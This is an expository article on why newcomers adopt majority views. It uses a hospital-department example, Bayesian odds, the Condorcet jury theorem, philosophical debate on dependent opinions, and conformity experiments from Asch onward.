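# Social conformity in belief updating: why new entrants adopt the majority view and how this shapes collective belief

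## What it means to adopt the majority view

Social conformity in belief updating is the tendency of people to move towards an opinion because most of their group already holds it. Psychologists have studied it since the first half of the twentieth century, anthropologists built it into models of cultural evolution in the 1980s, and economists took up the wider subject of learning from other people's choices in the early 1990s. It is especially relevant to new entrants, people who join a community after opinions on a question have already formed.

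A doctor, for example, joins a hospital department where nine of the twelve physicians treat a condition with treatment A and the other three use treatment B. She has read the trials and thinks they favour B, though not overwhelmingly. Nobody orders her to use either treatment, but a month later she is prescribing A.

A physician who prefers drug B joins a clinic where nine experienced colleagues prescribe drug A, and she starts prescribing A too. She may have decided that her colleagues probably know something she doesn't. She may still think B is better but not want to argue about it in her first month. Or the pharmacy may stock only A. The prescription records would look the same in all three cases, so a researcher couldn't tell from them whether she had changed her mind.

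### Evidence, belief, statement and action

The doctor's reading of the trials is private evidence, which is what a person has learned about a question independently of others' opinions. Social evidence is what she can infer from her colleagues' preference for A. If a colleague shows her the data from a trial she had missed, she can assess it herself, but if the colleague says only that the department uses A, she has to guess why. The reason could be twenty years of careful observation or a remark by a former head of department.

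Her belief is how probable she thinks it is that B is the better treatment. Her statement is what she says at the department's meetings, and her action is what she prescribes. These can differ, partly because belief has degrees and a prescription does not. If her confidence in B falls from 67 to 51 percent, she may not change any of her prescriptions, yet a further fall to 49 percent could change all of them. The majority view is the answer that most members currently state or act on, which may also differ from what they believe. For example, some of the nine physicians who use A may privately doubt it.

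Doctors who move to a new region tend to shift towards its way of practising. In *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, Molitor (2016) used claims from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, to follow cardiologists from 1998 to 2012, including 3,089 who moved to another regional market. A cardiologist can treat a heart attack patient with an early invasive procedure, cardiac catheterisation, or try drugs first, and regions differ in how often doctors choose the procedure. For each percentage point of difference between the old and new regions' rates, a mover's own rate shifted by about two thirds of a point towards the new region's; Molitor also gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8. A cardiologist who moved from a region with a rate of 38 percent to one with 48 percent would therefore typically go up by six to eight points. The shift happened almost immediately,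 with no further change even after eight years.

Such a quick change fits poorly with the idea that doctors who move slowly come round to the local opinion. If they learned slowly, their practice should drift towards the local norm over the years, and experienced doctors should change less than beginners. Molitor found no drift and little difference by experience. However, a doctor who took the local consensus as evidence on the day she arrived could also change this quickly, and the claims data don't record beliefs. Hospital capacity, financial incentives and legal risk may also change when a doctor moves, along with colleagues' opinions. The estimate fell only slightly when Molitor kept only patients whose hospitals had a catheterisation laboratory, so missing equipment is not the main explanation. The study is good evidence that newcomers' practice moves most of the way to the local norm,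 but much weaker evidence about what they think.

### Conformity and its two sources

In *Social Influence*, a review of the psychological research, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) define conformity as changing one's behaviour to match the responses of others. For questions of belief, the definition must also cover beliefs and statements, and it must include the reason for the change. Conformity is moving one's belief, statement or action towards the majority view because it is the majority view. A doctor who prescribes the same drug as her colleagues because the pharmacy has nothing else is not conforming, nor is a doctor who reads the same trial as they did and draws the same conclusion.

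Researchers on cultural evolution often use "conformity" in a narrower sense, to mean a disproportionate pull towards the majority. If three quarters of a department uses A, a newcomer who copies one colleague at random has a three-quarters chance of using A, and a conformist in the narrow sense has a higher chance. Random copying leaves the expected share of A in the group unchanged, while a disproportionate pull increases it. According to *Conformity in mate choice*, most early uses of the term described something weaker, a tendency to adopt an option more readily the more common it is.

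The usual account of why people conform comes from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. The paper defines informational influence as an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence to meet another's positive expectations, which means conforming to gain approval or avoid disapproval. A doctor is under informational influence if she thinks her colleagues probably know something, and under normative influence if she keeps quiet in meetings to avoid their disapproval. Deutsch and Gerard observed that the two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. People can say things they disbelieve in order to agree with others, and they can accept an opponent's belief as evidence without wanting to agree with the opponent.

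The two influences also tend to have different effects. *Influencing and Conforming*, a BCcampus textbook chapter, associates informational influence with a real change of opinion and normative influence, often, with public compliance, in which people change what they say or do but not their private opinion. However, a person who starts by complying may later come to believe the majority view. In the best-known conformity experiments, Solomon Asch's participants gave wrong answers about the length of lines after hearing others do so, which could reflect either compliance or a real change of opinion.

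Separating the two in practice is hard, as Cialdini and Goldstein acknowledge. Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016), in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, tried to do so with a medical task. Forty students at the University of Basel played assistant physicians choosing between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, using the patient's symptoms and other doctors' diagnoses already in the file. The experimenters told them that assistant physicians and the medical director were, on average, equally accurate on such cases. In one pair of scenarios, the file held a single earlier diagnosis, which exactly offset the participant's own evidence. Seventy percent of participants stuck to their own evidence when that diagnosis came from a fellow assistant, compared with 37.5 percent when it came from the medical director.

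Since the two diagnoses carried the same information, the gap looks like an effect of rank. But some participants may have ignored the instruction and assumed that a director knows better, which would make part of the effect informational. The participants were also students with no career at stake, whereas a real newcomer has to work with her medical director for years.

### How far evidence should move a belief

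Whether informational influence is reasonable depends on how much the majority's opinion is worth as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief, gives a way to work this out. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of a first answer divided by the probability of a second, before the evidence comes in. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first answer is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

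Suppose the doctor starts with no view, so her odds that B is better are 1 to 1. She then reads trials whose results would occur 60 percent of the time if B were better and 30 percent of the time if A were. The likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of B, so her odds become 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. When she joins the department, she learns that nine of her twelve colleagues prefer A. If such a majority is four times as likely to form when A is better as when B is, the likelihood ratio for B is 1/4. Her odds become 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, or 1 to 2, and the probability that B is better falls to one third. She should therefore prescribe A, whether or not she wants her colleagues' approval.

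The conclusion depends on the figure of four. If the majority's opinion were worth less than 2 to 1, she should keep to B. The multiplication also assumes that her colleagues' opinions reflect evidence beyond the trials she has read. If they formed their view from those same trials, the calculation counts some of the evidence twice, and the true ratio is smaller than the calculated one.

People do not follow the rule exactly. Schöbel and colleagues used logarithms to turn the multiplication into a sum, then estimated how much weight people give to each kind of evidence. Participants guessed which of two urns a ball came from, an abstract task that kept social pressure low. The rule gives both kinds of evidence a weight of 1, but participants typically gave about 0.78 to what they could infer from others' decisions and about 1.22 to their own draw. With those weights, the doctor would put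 the probability of B at about 44 percent instead of 33, so she would still prescribe A, but with less confidence.

### From one doctor to the department

If the next few doctors to arrive also take up A after seeing what their colleagues do, the department is herding. Herding is a run of people making the same choice after observing one another, whatever the cause. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) list four explanations that earlier writers had offered for uniform behaviour: penalties for deviants, benefits that grow as more people do the same thing, a simple preference for conforming, and people telling each other what works. They add a fifth, informational cascades.

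In an informational cascade, each person rationally makes the same choice whatever their private evidence says, so their choices stop revealing that evidence. The doctor's figures show how one can arise. If her reading of the trials can never be worth more than 2 to 1, a majority for A worth 4 to 1 will always outweigh it. She will prescribe A whichever drug the trials favour, so the next arrival can learn nothing about the trials from watching her.

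Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that herding does not require a cascade. Suppose some doctors find trial evidence that favors B by 5 to 1. They would prescribe B despite the majority, so each newcomer who prescribes A gives others a little information, because her choice shows that she found no evidence that strong. A long run of prescriptions for A could come from a cascade or from herding without one. To tell the two apart in the laboratory, Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, elicited participants' beliefs as well as their choices.

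Lock-in is a lasting majority for the option that fewer people would choose if they judged without social influence. Suppose six in ten doctors in a department would pick treatment B after reading the trials on their own. If the department still prefers treatment A for years, even as its staff come and go, it has locked in A. A is not necessarily the worse treatment, since the trials may mislead most readers. Self-correction happens when the majority shifts to the better-supported option after an early lead for the other. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) observed this in the laboratory in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*. In long sequences of decisions, cascades repeatedly collapsed and formed again, and when a new cascade reversed the old one, it usually favored the correct answer.

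Tonsillectomy may be a medical case of both. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite medical writers who describe how surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, for decades, without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938, some English regions performed the operation at half the national rate and others at three times the national rate, and only local medical opinion could account for the difference. The operation later became less common. However, the definition of lock-in depends on what each surgeon would have decided alone, and nobody recorded that.

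### Why new entrants matter

New entrants usually have little private evidence. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that much of what people call peer pressure is inexperienced people learning from others' decisions. They add that most doctors do not follow the latest research closely and may imitate when in doubt. A newcomer whose own evidence gives odds of only 1.2 to 1 should defer to almost any majority that carries real information, and the doctor in the example defers even though her evidence is stronger than that.

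New entrants also encounter an opinion that has already formed. The nine physicians may have come to prefer A one at a time, through arguments and experience with patients, or most of them may have copied a senior colleague. The newcomer sees that all nine use A but rarely sees how they came to prefer it, so she can easily misjudge how strongly their agreement supports A.

Once the doctor adopts A, the tally goes from nine out of twelve to ten out of thirteen. The next newcomer therefore meets a slightly larger majority, even though the only new evidence to enter the department favoured B. Suppose that the original nine each judged for themselves, and that six of them now retire and are replaced by six doctors who follow the majority. The tally is still ten out of thirteen, but only three of the ten chose A by weighing the evidence.

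The doctor's decision raises two questions. When is it reasonable for her to follow the majority against her own reading of the evidence, and what happens to the department's beliefs when many of its members do the same? Following the majority can help her while harming her colleagues. On the figures above, it makes her more likely to give the right treatment, but it also means that her colleagues don't see what she learned from the trials. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an information externality, in which each person does what is best on the evidence they have and the people who come later are worse off as a result.

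## When agreement among others is good evidence

The doctor followed her colleagues because she assumed that a majority like theirs was four times as likely to form if A was the better treatment as if it was not. To calculate that ratio, she would need to know how often each colleague is right and whether they formed their opinions independently.

### The odds for a majority

Suppose treatments A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone gives an opinion, and each colleague independently picks the better one with probability *p*. Independence here means that for someone who already knew which treatment was better, one colleague's opinion would not help predict another's. Competent doctors can be independent in this sense and still agree often, because each is likely to pick the better treatment.

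If *a* colleagues prefer A and *b* prefer B, the probability of those opinions is p^a × (1 − p)^b if A is better, and (1 − p)^a × p^b if B is better. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for A:

(p / (1 − p))^L

Here L is *a* − *b*, the majority's lead. The doctor's private evidence favours B. If evidence of that kind points to the better treatment with probability *q*, it is worth odds of q / (1 − q) for B. She should therefore follow the majority when

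(p / (1 − p))^L > q / (1 − q)

Suppose a newcomer's colleagues are split between A and B, with most favoring A, while her own evidence favors B. The colleagues judge independently and are each right 60 percent of the time, so each opinion gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for the option it supports. Her evidence is right 80 percent of the time, so it gives odds of 4 to 1 for B. If A leads by three colleagues, their opinions together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, for A, so she should keep to B. If A leads by four, the odds rise to about 5.1 to 1, which slightly outweighs her evidence, so she should switch to A.

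| Lead for A | Likelihood ratio for A | Probability that A is better, after counting her own evidence for B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 56% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 87% |

In the department of twelve, A leads by six, nine to three. A likelihood ratio of four for this majority implies that each colleague is right only about 56 percent of the time. If each were right 60 percent of the time, the ratio would be more than 11.

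Under this formula, only the size of the majority's lead matters, so a vote of 4 to 0 is evidence as strong as a vote of 12 to 8 or 100 to 96. Schöbel and colleagues also show that opposing opinions cancel out.

This holds only if the newcomer knows how accurate her colleagues are. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that they are right 70 percent of the time on this question or just guessing. A vote of 4 to 0 is then worth about 4.3 to 1, and a vote of 12 to 8 only about 1.9 to 1, because such a close split among twenty people suggests that they are guessing. She therefore has good reason to consider the proportion as well as the lead.

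### The Condorcet jury theorem

The best-known result about majorities and truth is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group with an odd number of members votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The members vote independently, and each has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right increases and approaches certainty. If each member is right less than half the time, that chance falls toward zero instead.

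If each member of a group is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time in a group of three, 75 percent in a group of eleven and 98 percent in a group of 101.

These figures are averages over all the ways the vote could go, whereas the odds formula uses the actual split. If a group of eleven divides six to five, the majority has only a 60 percent chance of being right, compared with about 99 percent if the group is unanimous. The averages are useful to a newcomer who has to decide in advance whether to trust the majority or herself. If her own evidence is right 80 percent of the time, the group needs at least seventeen such members for its majority to be more reliable than she is. She would do better still by combining the actual split with her own evidence.

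### Shared sources

Condorcet's theorem gives much less support for trusting a majority when the group's members share sources. Suppose 101 doctors each adopt the recommendation of one of three textbooks, and no more than half of them follow the same textbook. Each textbook is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. A treatment needs the support of at least two textbooks to win a majority, so the majority of the 101 doctors is right 65 percent of the time, the same as the majority of three independent doctors who are each right 60 percent of the time.

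Shared sources can change what a newcomer should decide. Suppose the doctor whose evidence favors B by 4 to 1 joins a hospital where twelve physicians use A and four use B. If all sixteen had judged independently, the lead of eight would favor A by 25.6 to 1, and she should switch to A. Then she learns that the twelve all took their view from two senior physicians, who assessed the treatments separately and are no more accurate than anyone else. The other four use B only because their previous hospital stocked it, so their choice isn't evidence for either treatment. The sixteen opinions therefore rest on only two assessments, which together favor A by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. Her own evidence outweighs this, so she should keep to B, which has a 64 percent probability of being the better treatment.

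If the four had each assessed the treatments for themselves, four independent assessments would favour B and two would favour A. The newcomer should then become more confident in B, despite a three-to-one majority against it.

People can also share a source without copying each other. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) gives the example of students whose teacher explains some topics well and others badly. They tend to get the same questions wrong, even if nobody copies. Similarly, suppose a group of doctors all read the same trials. The trials favour the better treatment 80 percent of the time, and each doctor interprets them correctly 70 percent of the time. As the number of doctors grows, the majority becomes almost certain to interpret the trials correctly, but its chance of picking the better treatment never exceeds 80 percent. A newcomer who has read those trials can learn from her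 colleagues that she misread them, but not that the trials were misleading.

### Do followers add any weight?

Philosophers disagree about whether an opinion that depends entirely on someone else's can ever count as additional evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson choosing between disagreeing experts should side with the larger number. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the layperson has already taken the guru's opinion into account, Goldman argues, the followers' agreement should not change her view, however many of them there are.

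His argument uses the likelihood ratio. Let X be the guru, Y a follower and H the claim they both believe. The likelihood ratio for their joint agreement is the product of two fractions:

[P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)]

Suppose X holds an opinion and Y agrees. To find how much Y's agreement adds to the value of X's opinion alone, divide the probability that Y would agree if X were right by the probability that Y would agree if X were wrong. A blind follower agrees in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y adopts only 80 percent of X's opinions, or 40 percent, but is equally likely to adopt the true and the false ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

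Y's agreement is evidence for X's opinion only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y might reach the opinion independently, for example by running another experiment. Or Y might start from X's reasons, look for objections that X missed, and accept the conclusion only after answering them. A doctor who adopts her department head's view after checking his reasoning therefore adds evidence for it, even if she would never have considered the question without him.

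John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman rejects this because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third expert. He accepts that numbers may be decisive when nearly all the other experts take one side, but a smaller group can provide stronger evidence if its members are more reliable or more independent. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he writes, a layperson who knew how each group forms its beliefs would still have no reason to side with the creationists.

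Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's principle that dependent opinions add nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, explain his objection with the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions several sensible people adopt because they know his record. Coady argues that even if these people are poor forecasters themselves, they may be good judges of forecasters, and if so, their trust is a reason to believe him.

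Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90 percent of the time, or poor, and right 50 percent of the time. His prediction then has a 70 percent chance of being right. If a follower who always trusts good forecasters, but trusts poor ones only half the time, decides to trust this one, that chance rises to about 77 percent. More followers who judged him separately would raise it further, but never above 90 percent, because their trust is evidence only that he is a good forecaster. Independent forecasters who agreed with his prediction could raise it almost to 100 percent.

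So Coady is right about such followers, but this doesn't refute Goldman's formula. The second fraction is greater than 1 in this example because people who trust good forecasters more readily are also more likely to agree with a forecaster when he is right, even though they don't directly distinguish true predictions from false ones.

Jennifer Lackey went further in her 2013 chapter in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*. Her argument, as Barnett presents it, concerns epistemic peers, people who have equally good evidence and reason equally well about a question. Suppose one peer relies completely on another. If she does so autonomously, by assessing his reliability and watching for signs of error, her agreement adds some support to his view. If she merely parrots him, she is forming her belief irrationally and so isn't his peer. Lackey concludes that neither case requires a special principle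 that dependent opinions don't count.

Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken by its strut, and one person, Dawn, tells it by how the chicken moves its head. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions together provide the result of only one method. All of them are Dawn's peers, so Lackey's explanation does not apply, and some principle about dependence is needed after all.

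Barnett proposes that a second opinion is completely dependent on a first if someone who knew how both people form their opinions could have been certain in advance that the second would follow from the first. The strut-watchers meet this condition although they have never influenced one another. The definition also covers followers who have vetted their source. If an observer doesn't yet know whether a student trusts his classmate, the student's decision to copy her answer gives the observer evidence that he thinks she is reliable. If the observer already knows that he trusts her, his copying adds nothing. The evidence in these cases comes from the vetting, and the extra answer is only a sign of it.

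When someone neither copies blindly nor judges independently, the value of their agreement depends on how often they would have caught a mistake. Barnett gives the example of two students who are each right five times out of six, or 83 percent of the time. If the second student reaches the same answer as the first independently, the probability that it is right rises to 96 percent, but if he copied blindly, it stays at 83. Barnett also describes a student who copies but has a 50 percent chance of catching and correcting an error. If this student never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, his agreement doubles the odds that the answer is right, raising the probability to 91 percent.

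His most useful example for new entrants is a student who asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She is a majority-follower, someone who takes whichever view is ahead, by whatever margin. If each friend works alone and is right five times out of six, she is right about 93 percent of the time, more often than any of them. But her answer adds no information for anyone who has already seen the other three. A newcomer who can ask only one colleague might do well to ask a majority-follower, but one who has already asked the three people that colleague followed would be wrong to count the colleague as a fourth opinion.

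Dependence does not always make agreement weaker evidence. Barnett points out that two people with complementary skills, who rarely make mistakes on the same questions, agree on wrong answers less often than independent people would, so their agreement is worth more. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects more generally to treating statistical independence as valuable in itself. Dependent groups agree more often, but the degree of dependence doesn't determine whether the extra agreement is on true or false hypotheses. Two experts who talk to each other may rule out alternatives that neither could have ruled out alone. Wright values groups whose members bring different perspectives and use them to challenge a hypothesis before accepting it.

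How much the doctor can learn from her colleagues' agreement depends on whether each of them would probably have disagreed if the others had been wrong. Even if they influenced one another, their agreement may be strong evidence if they argued about the trials for months and several would have held out against a weak case. But if they all copied the head of department on their first day, their agreement is little better evidence than his opinion alone.

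### How people weigh numbers

*The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people use others' answers in the ways that should work best in theory. Its four experiments involved 255 people, nearly all students at the University of St Andrews. Every problem had two possible answers, and participants earned a bonus based on their performance.

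In the first two experiments, participants answered alone, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then saw how other people had answered and could change their own answers. One task was to pick the richer of two virtual feeding sites after briefly seeing the apples at each. The other was to say whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles. The experimenters varied the number of other people and how much they agreed, using splits of 4 to 0, 6 to 2, 8 to 4, 5 to 3 and 7 to 5.

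In both experiments, participants were more likely to switch to an opposing majority when it was more one-sided and when they were less confident in their own answer. Relying on confidence was sensible because unconfident participants were wrong more often. The number of other people had a small effect in the first experiment and no detectable effect in the second, once Morgan and colleagues accounted for the level of agreement.

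Under the simple odds formula, splits of 4 to 0, 6 to 2 and 8 to 4 should be equally persuasive, since each has a lead of four. Participants in the second experiment seem to have responded mainly to the proportion in the majority. That may not be a mistake, because they didn't know exactly how accurate other people were, and a divided group is some evidence that the problem is hard for everyone.

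In the last two experiments, participants chose between studying a problem themselves, which reduced their bonus, and seeing others' answers. They chose to see others' answers more often when more people had answered, when the experimenters had told them the problem was difficult, and when studying it cost more. In the third experiment, participants got better at the tasks with practice and relied less on the answers of one or three people, but no less on the answers of five.

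Participants also stuck to their own answers quite firmly. They showed conformity in the narrow sense, a disproportionate pull towards the majority, only when they were unsure, many people had answered, and more than a bare majority agreed. This fits with what Schöbel and colleagues found, that people give their private evidence more weight than they should under Bayes' rule. A newcomer who is confident for bad reasons may therefore ignore a majority that she ought to follow.

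These tasks were about apples, shapes and sounds, on which participants had no previous opinions. *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating* (Orticio, Martí and Kidd, 2022) used real and mostly implausible claims, such as that the earth is flat. American adults rated how likely each claim was to be true and guessed how many people out of 100 believed it. They later saw how many of ten survey respondents believed each claim, and rated the claims again. This proportion roughly matched the participant's guess for half of the claims, and was 40 percentage points further toward the unsupported belief for the other half.

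In the first experiment, with 366 people in the analysis, the inflated numbers raised participants' estimates of how common the beliefs were by 21 points. Their ratings of how likely the claims were to be true rose by 5.4 points, compared with 0.5 points when the numbers matched their expectations. A second experiment with 202 people, who thought they were taking a memory test, gave similar results. The numbers had more effect on people who had been unsure at the start, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. The small change in ratings was reasonable, because agreement among ten strangers whose reasons are unknown is weak evidence for a claim such as that the earth is flat.

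### Repeated and independent sources

Both research teams found that people respond in broadly reasonable ways to the size of a majority, its unity and their own uncertainty. Neither team varied whether the other people had formed their opinions separately. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) varied this in *The Illusion of Consensus*, and their participants performed much worse.

In the first experiment, 240 American adults read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four articles that predicted improvement and one that did not, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same five articles, except that all four positive ones cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

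In the odds formula, four experts against one give a lead of three, and one against one gives no lead. If participants had counted experts, those who read a single expert cited four times would have been about as confident as those who saw one article on each side. Instead they were 13 points more confident, and readers of four independent experts were 15 points more confident. The 2-point difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

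The result was not simply due to participants missing the repetition. They were good at picking out the experts they had read about from a list of ten names, and the result was the same among those who identified every source correctly. Asking about the sources before the confidence rating also made no real difference in a third experiment.

Coady's argument could defend these readers, since four journalists who cite the same expert may have checked that he was the best person to ask. Yousif and colleagues tried to rule this out in their second experiment by replacing the journalists with students who had no expertise and had written essays about a proposed Swedish tax policy. They also put the same six facts into every essay in favour, so that reading four gave no more information than reading one. The four essays still raised confidence by 12 points when they cited different sources and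 by 11 when they cited the same one.

The defence may still partly hold, since the sources were real economic foundations and a reader could take repeated citation of one as a sign that it was prominent. But it is hard to see why that should count as much as the agreement of three more foundations. Repetition may also make a conclusion more convincing just by making it familiar. Economists have described a similar error, called redundancy neglect, in sequences of choices.

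People seem to understand that independence matters. In a fourth experiment, participants said that a consensus from independent sources was more believable than one from a single source, but immediately afterwards they were equally confident in both. Yousif and colleagues also found that people discount repetition when the reports concern something someone could see directly, such as an event with witnesses. The problem arises with opinions and forecasts, which are closer to what a newcomer hears from her colleagues. She could know that twelve physicians took their view from two, accept that this makes their agreement weaker evidence, and still give it nearly as much weight as twelve separate opinions.

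## Social pressure and the gap between stated and private belief

To judge how much weight to give her colleagues' agreement, the doctor needs to know what they believe. But she hears only what they say, and people sometimes say things they don't believe because everyone else in the room has said them.

### Asch's line experiments

The psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would agree with a group that was plainly wrong. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he describes gathering seven to nine male college students in a classroom and showing them two cards. One card had a single line, and the other had three, one of which was the same length. The students took turns saying aloud which line matched. All but one of them were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student did not know this and heard nearly all the others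 answer before his turn.

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), students picked the line that matched another in length. The task was easy, since the wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch. The 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's made errors less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 who faced a unanimous majority made errors on 36.8 percent of the trials where the majority was wrong.

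Participants varied widely around that average. About a quarter of the 123 never gave a wrong answer, while slightly more than a quarter went along with the majority at least eight times out of twelve. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists portray human nature, objects that accounts of the experiments usually stress the conformity, although about two thirds of the answers were independent. Asch also pointed out that most answers were correct.

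Asch then varied the size of the majority. A single opponent had almost no effect, with errors on 3.6 percent of trials. Two opponents raised the figure to 13.6 percent and three to 31.8 percent, but larger majorities, of up to fifteen, had little more effect than three. When one other person gave the correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. If this ally joined the majority after six trials, their errors rose to about the level of participants who had never had one. If he left the room instead, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, their errors rose less.

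In another variant, 14 participants heard the majority speak but wrote their own answers on paper. They made errors on 12.5 percent of trials, about a third of the usual rate. When the majority picked the line that was furthest off, no participant chose it. The answers were not completely private, because all but one participant assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the majority's.

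### Later replications

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used a line task like Asch's. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that it tended to be higher in countries with more collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, give the average error rate Bond and Smith found as 25 percent, somewhat below Asch's. Their own replication, at the University of Bern, came closer to Asch's rate. Each of the 210 participants sat with five people working for the experimenters. Participants who received only a flat fee gave the wrong answer on 33 percent of the trials where the other five did. Among those who also earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate was 25 percent, so a small reward for accuracy reduced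 conformity by about a quarter.

Franzen and Mader also asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of participants agreed, compared with 29 percent when the rest of the group said they shouldn't. Across the five questions, the group's answers shifted participants' answers by an average of 38 percentage points. This is a large effect on what people say about politics, but the study didn't measure participants' political opinions in private. They answered these questions aloud in front of the group, and the questionnaire they later filled in alone was about their personalities. Many of them may also have had no firm view about the power of trade unions before the experiment.

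How much people conform may depend on who is in the majority. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* summarises a 2019 replication with political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, who conformed more when the majority came from their own group. But Asch found no clear difference in conformity between students at a small college, where the participant often knew the others, and students at two other colleges, where he knew them far less often.

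### Fear of standing out or reasonable inference

Asch's participants may have given in because they were afraid to stand out, but they may also have reasonably inferred that the group was right. If people who judge such lines alone are right more than 99 percent of the time, seven who agree should easily outweigh one person's eyesight under the odds calculation, provided the seven judged independently.

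When Asch interviewed his participants afterwards, some who had gone along with the majority said they had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right". Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves and tried to hide it. Many suspected that the rest were following the first speaker but still went along. Some participants privately came to think that the majority was right but kept giving the correct answer because they felt obliged to report what they saw. The interviews can't establish how common each reason was, since everyone who had yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

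In one variant of Asch's experiment, participants wrote their answers down instead of saying them aloud, and errors fell from 37 to 12.5 percent. They had heard the same evidence as those who spoke, so the drop suggests that much of the original effect came from having to disagree in public. In another variant, one person disagreed with the majority by choosing a line that was even further from the right length. Participants' errors fell to 9 percent, roughly the level they reached with a truthful ally. Since this person gave no support to the correct answer, he probably helped mainly by ensuring that the participant was no longer the only one to disagree. He may also have weakened the majority as evidence by showing that people in the room could see the same lines differently.

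Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences in an experiment with 101 students at New York University. Participants who heard three other people's answers face to face made an average of 7.1 errors on the 24 trials where the others were wrong. In an anonymous condition, participants sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, while lights showed what they believed were three other people's answers. They still averaged 5.9 errors. People judging alone make almost none, so most of the conformity remained when nobody could see who had given which answer. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people were partly treating the others' answers as information.

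This is a much smaller drop than Asch found with written answers. One reason may be that many participants didn't realise they were anonymous, according to questionnaires they filled in afterwards. They also thought their answers would light up on the other participants' panels, whereas Asch's participants who wrote their answers showed them to nobody in the group. Asch's variant is therefore the better test of privacy, although its sample of 14 people is small.

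Two further conditions point towards normative influence. Deutsch and Gerard told some anonymous participants that their group was competing against nineteen others, and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. This gave anyone who cared only about the right answer more reason to trust their own eyes on an easy task, but errors rose to 12.5, more than double the number in the ordinary anonymous condition. Seven of these fifteen participants mentioned feeling obliged to the group, while nobody in the ordinary condition did. Other participants wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's. Those who used a sheet of paper that they later threw away averaged fewer than two errors, both face to face and anonymously. Writing an answer down didn't make the others' answers weaker evidence, so a person who was only weighing evidence should have changed their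 mind about as often as someone who hadn't written anything.

The effect of rewarding accuracy also depends on how hard the question is. In a 1996 experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, Robert Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify or describe men they had briefly seen, after hearing two others agree on a wrong answer. Some participants could win $20 for being among the most accurate. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15 percent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard.

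This pattern makes sense if both influences are at work. People already know the answer to an easy question, and a prize gives them a reason to put up with the embarrassment of saying it. When the question is hard, someone who badly wants to be right has good reason to pay attention to other people. Franzen and Mader consider the research on rewards inconclusive, and Baron's sample was small. But difficulty might also explain why, in a 2020 online study, people paid for correct answers to trivia questions chose the most popular answer more often.

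Choosing between two medical treatments is usually more like answering a hard question than an easy one. A newcomer who follows her colleagues is probably treating their opinions as evidence more than Asch's participants did, although she also has to keep working with them.

### How pressure spoils the evidence

When group members say what they think the others want to hear, their statements become worse evidence for everyone who listens. In the department discussed earlier, nine physicians say they prefer treatment A and three say they prefer B. Suppose that each privately picks the better treatment 60 percent of the time, but that half of those who prefer B say A to avoid an argument. Then about three of the nine who say A probably prefer B, which would make the private split six to six.

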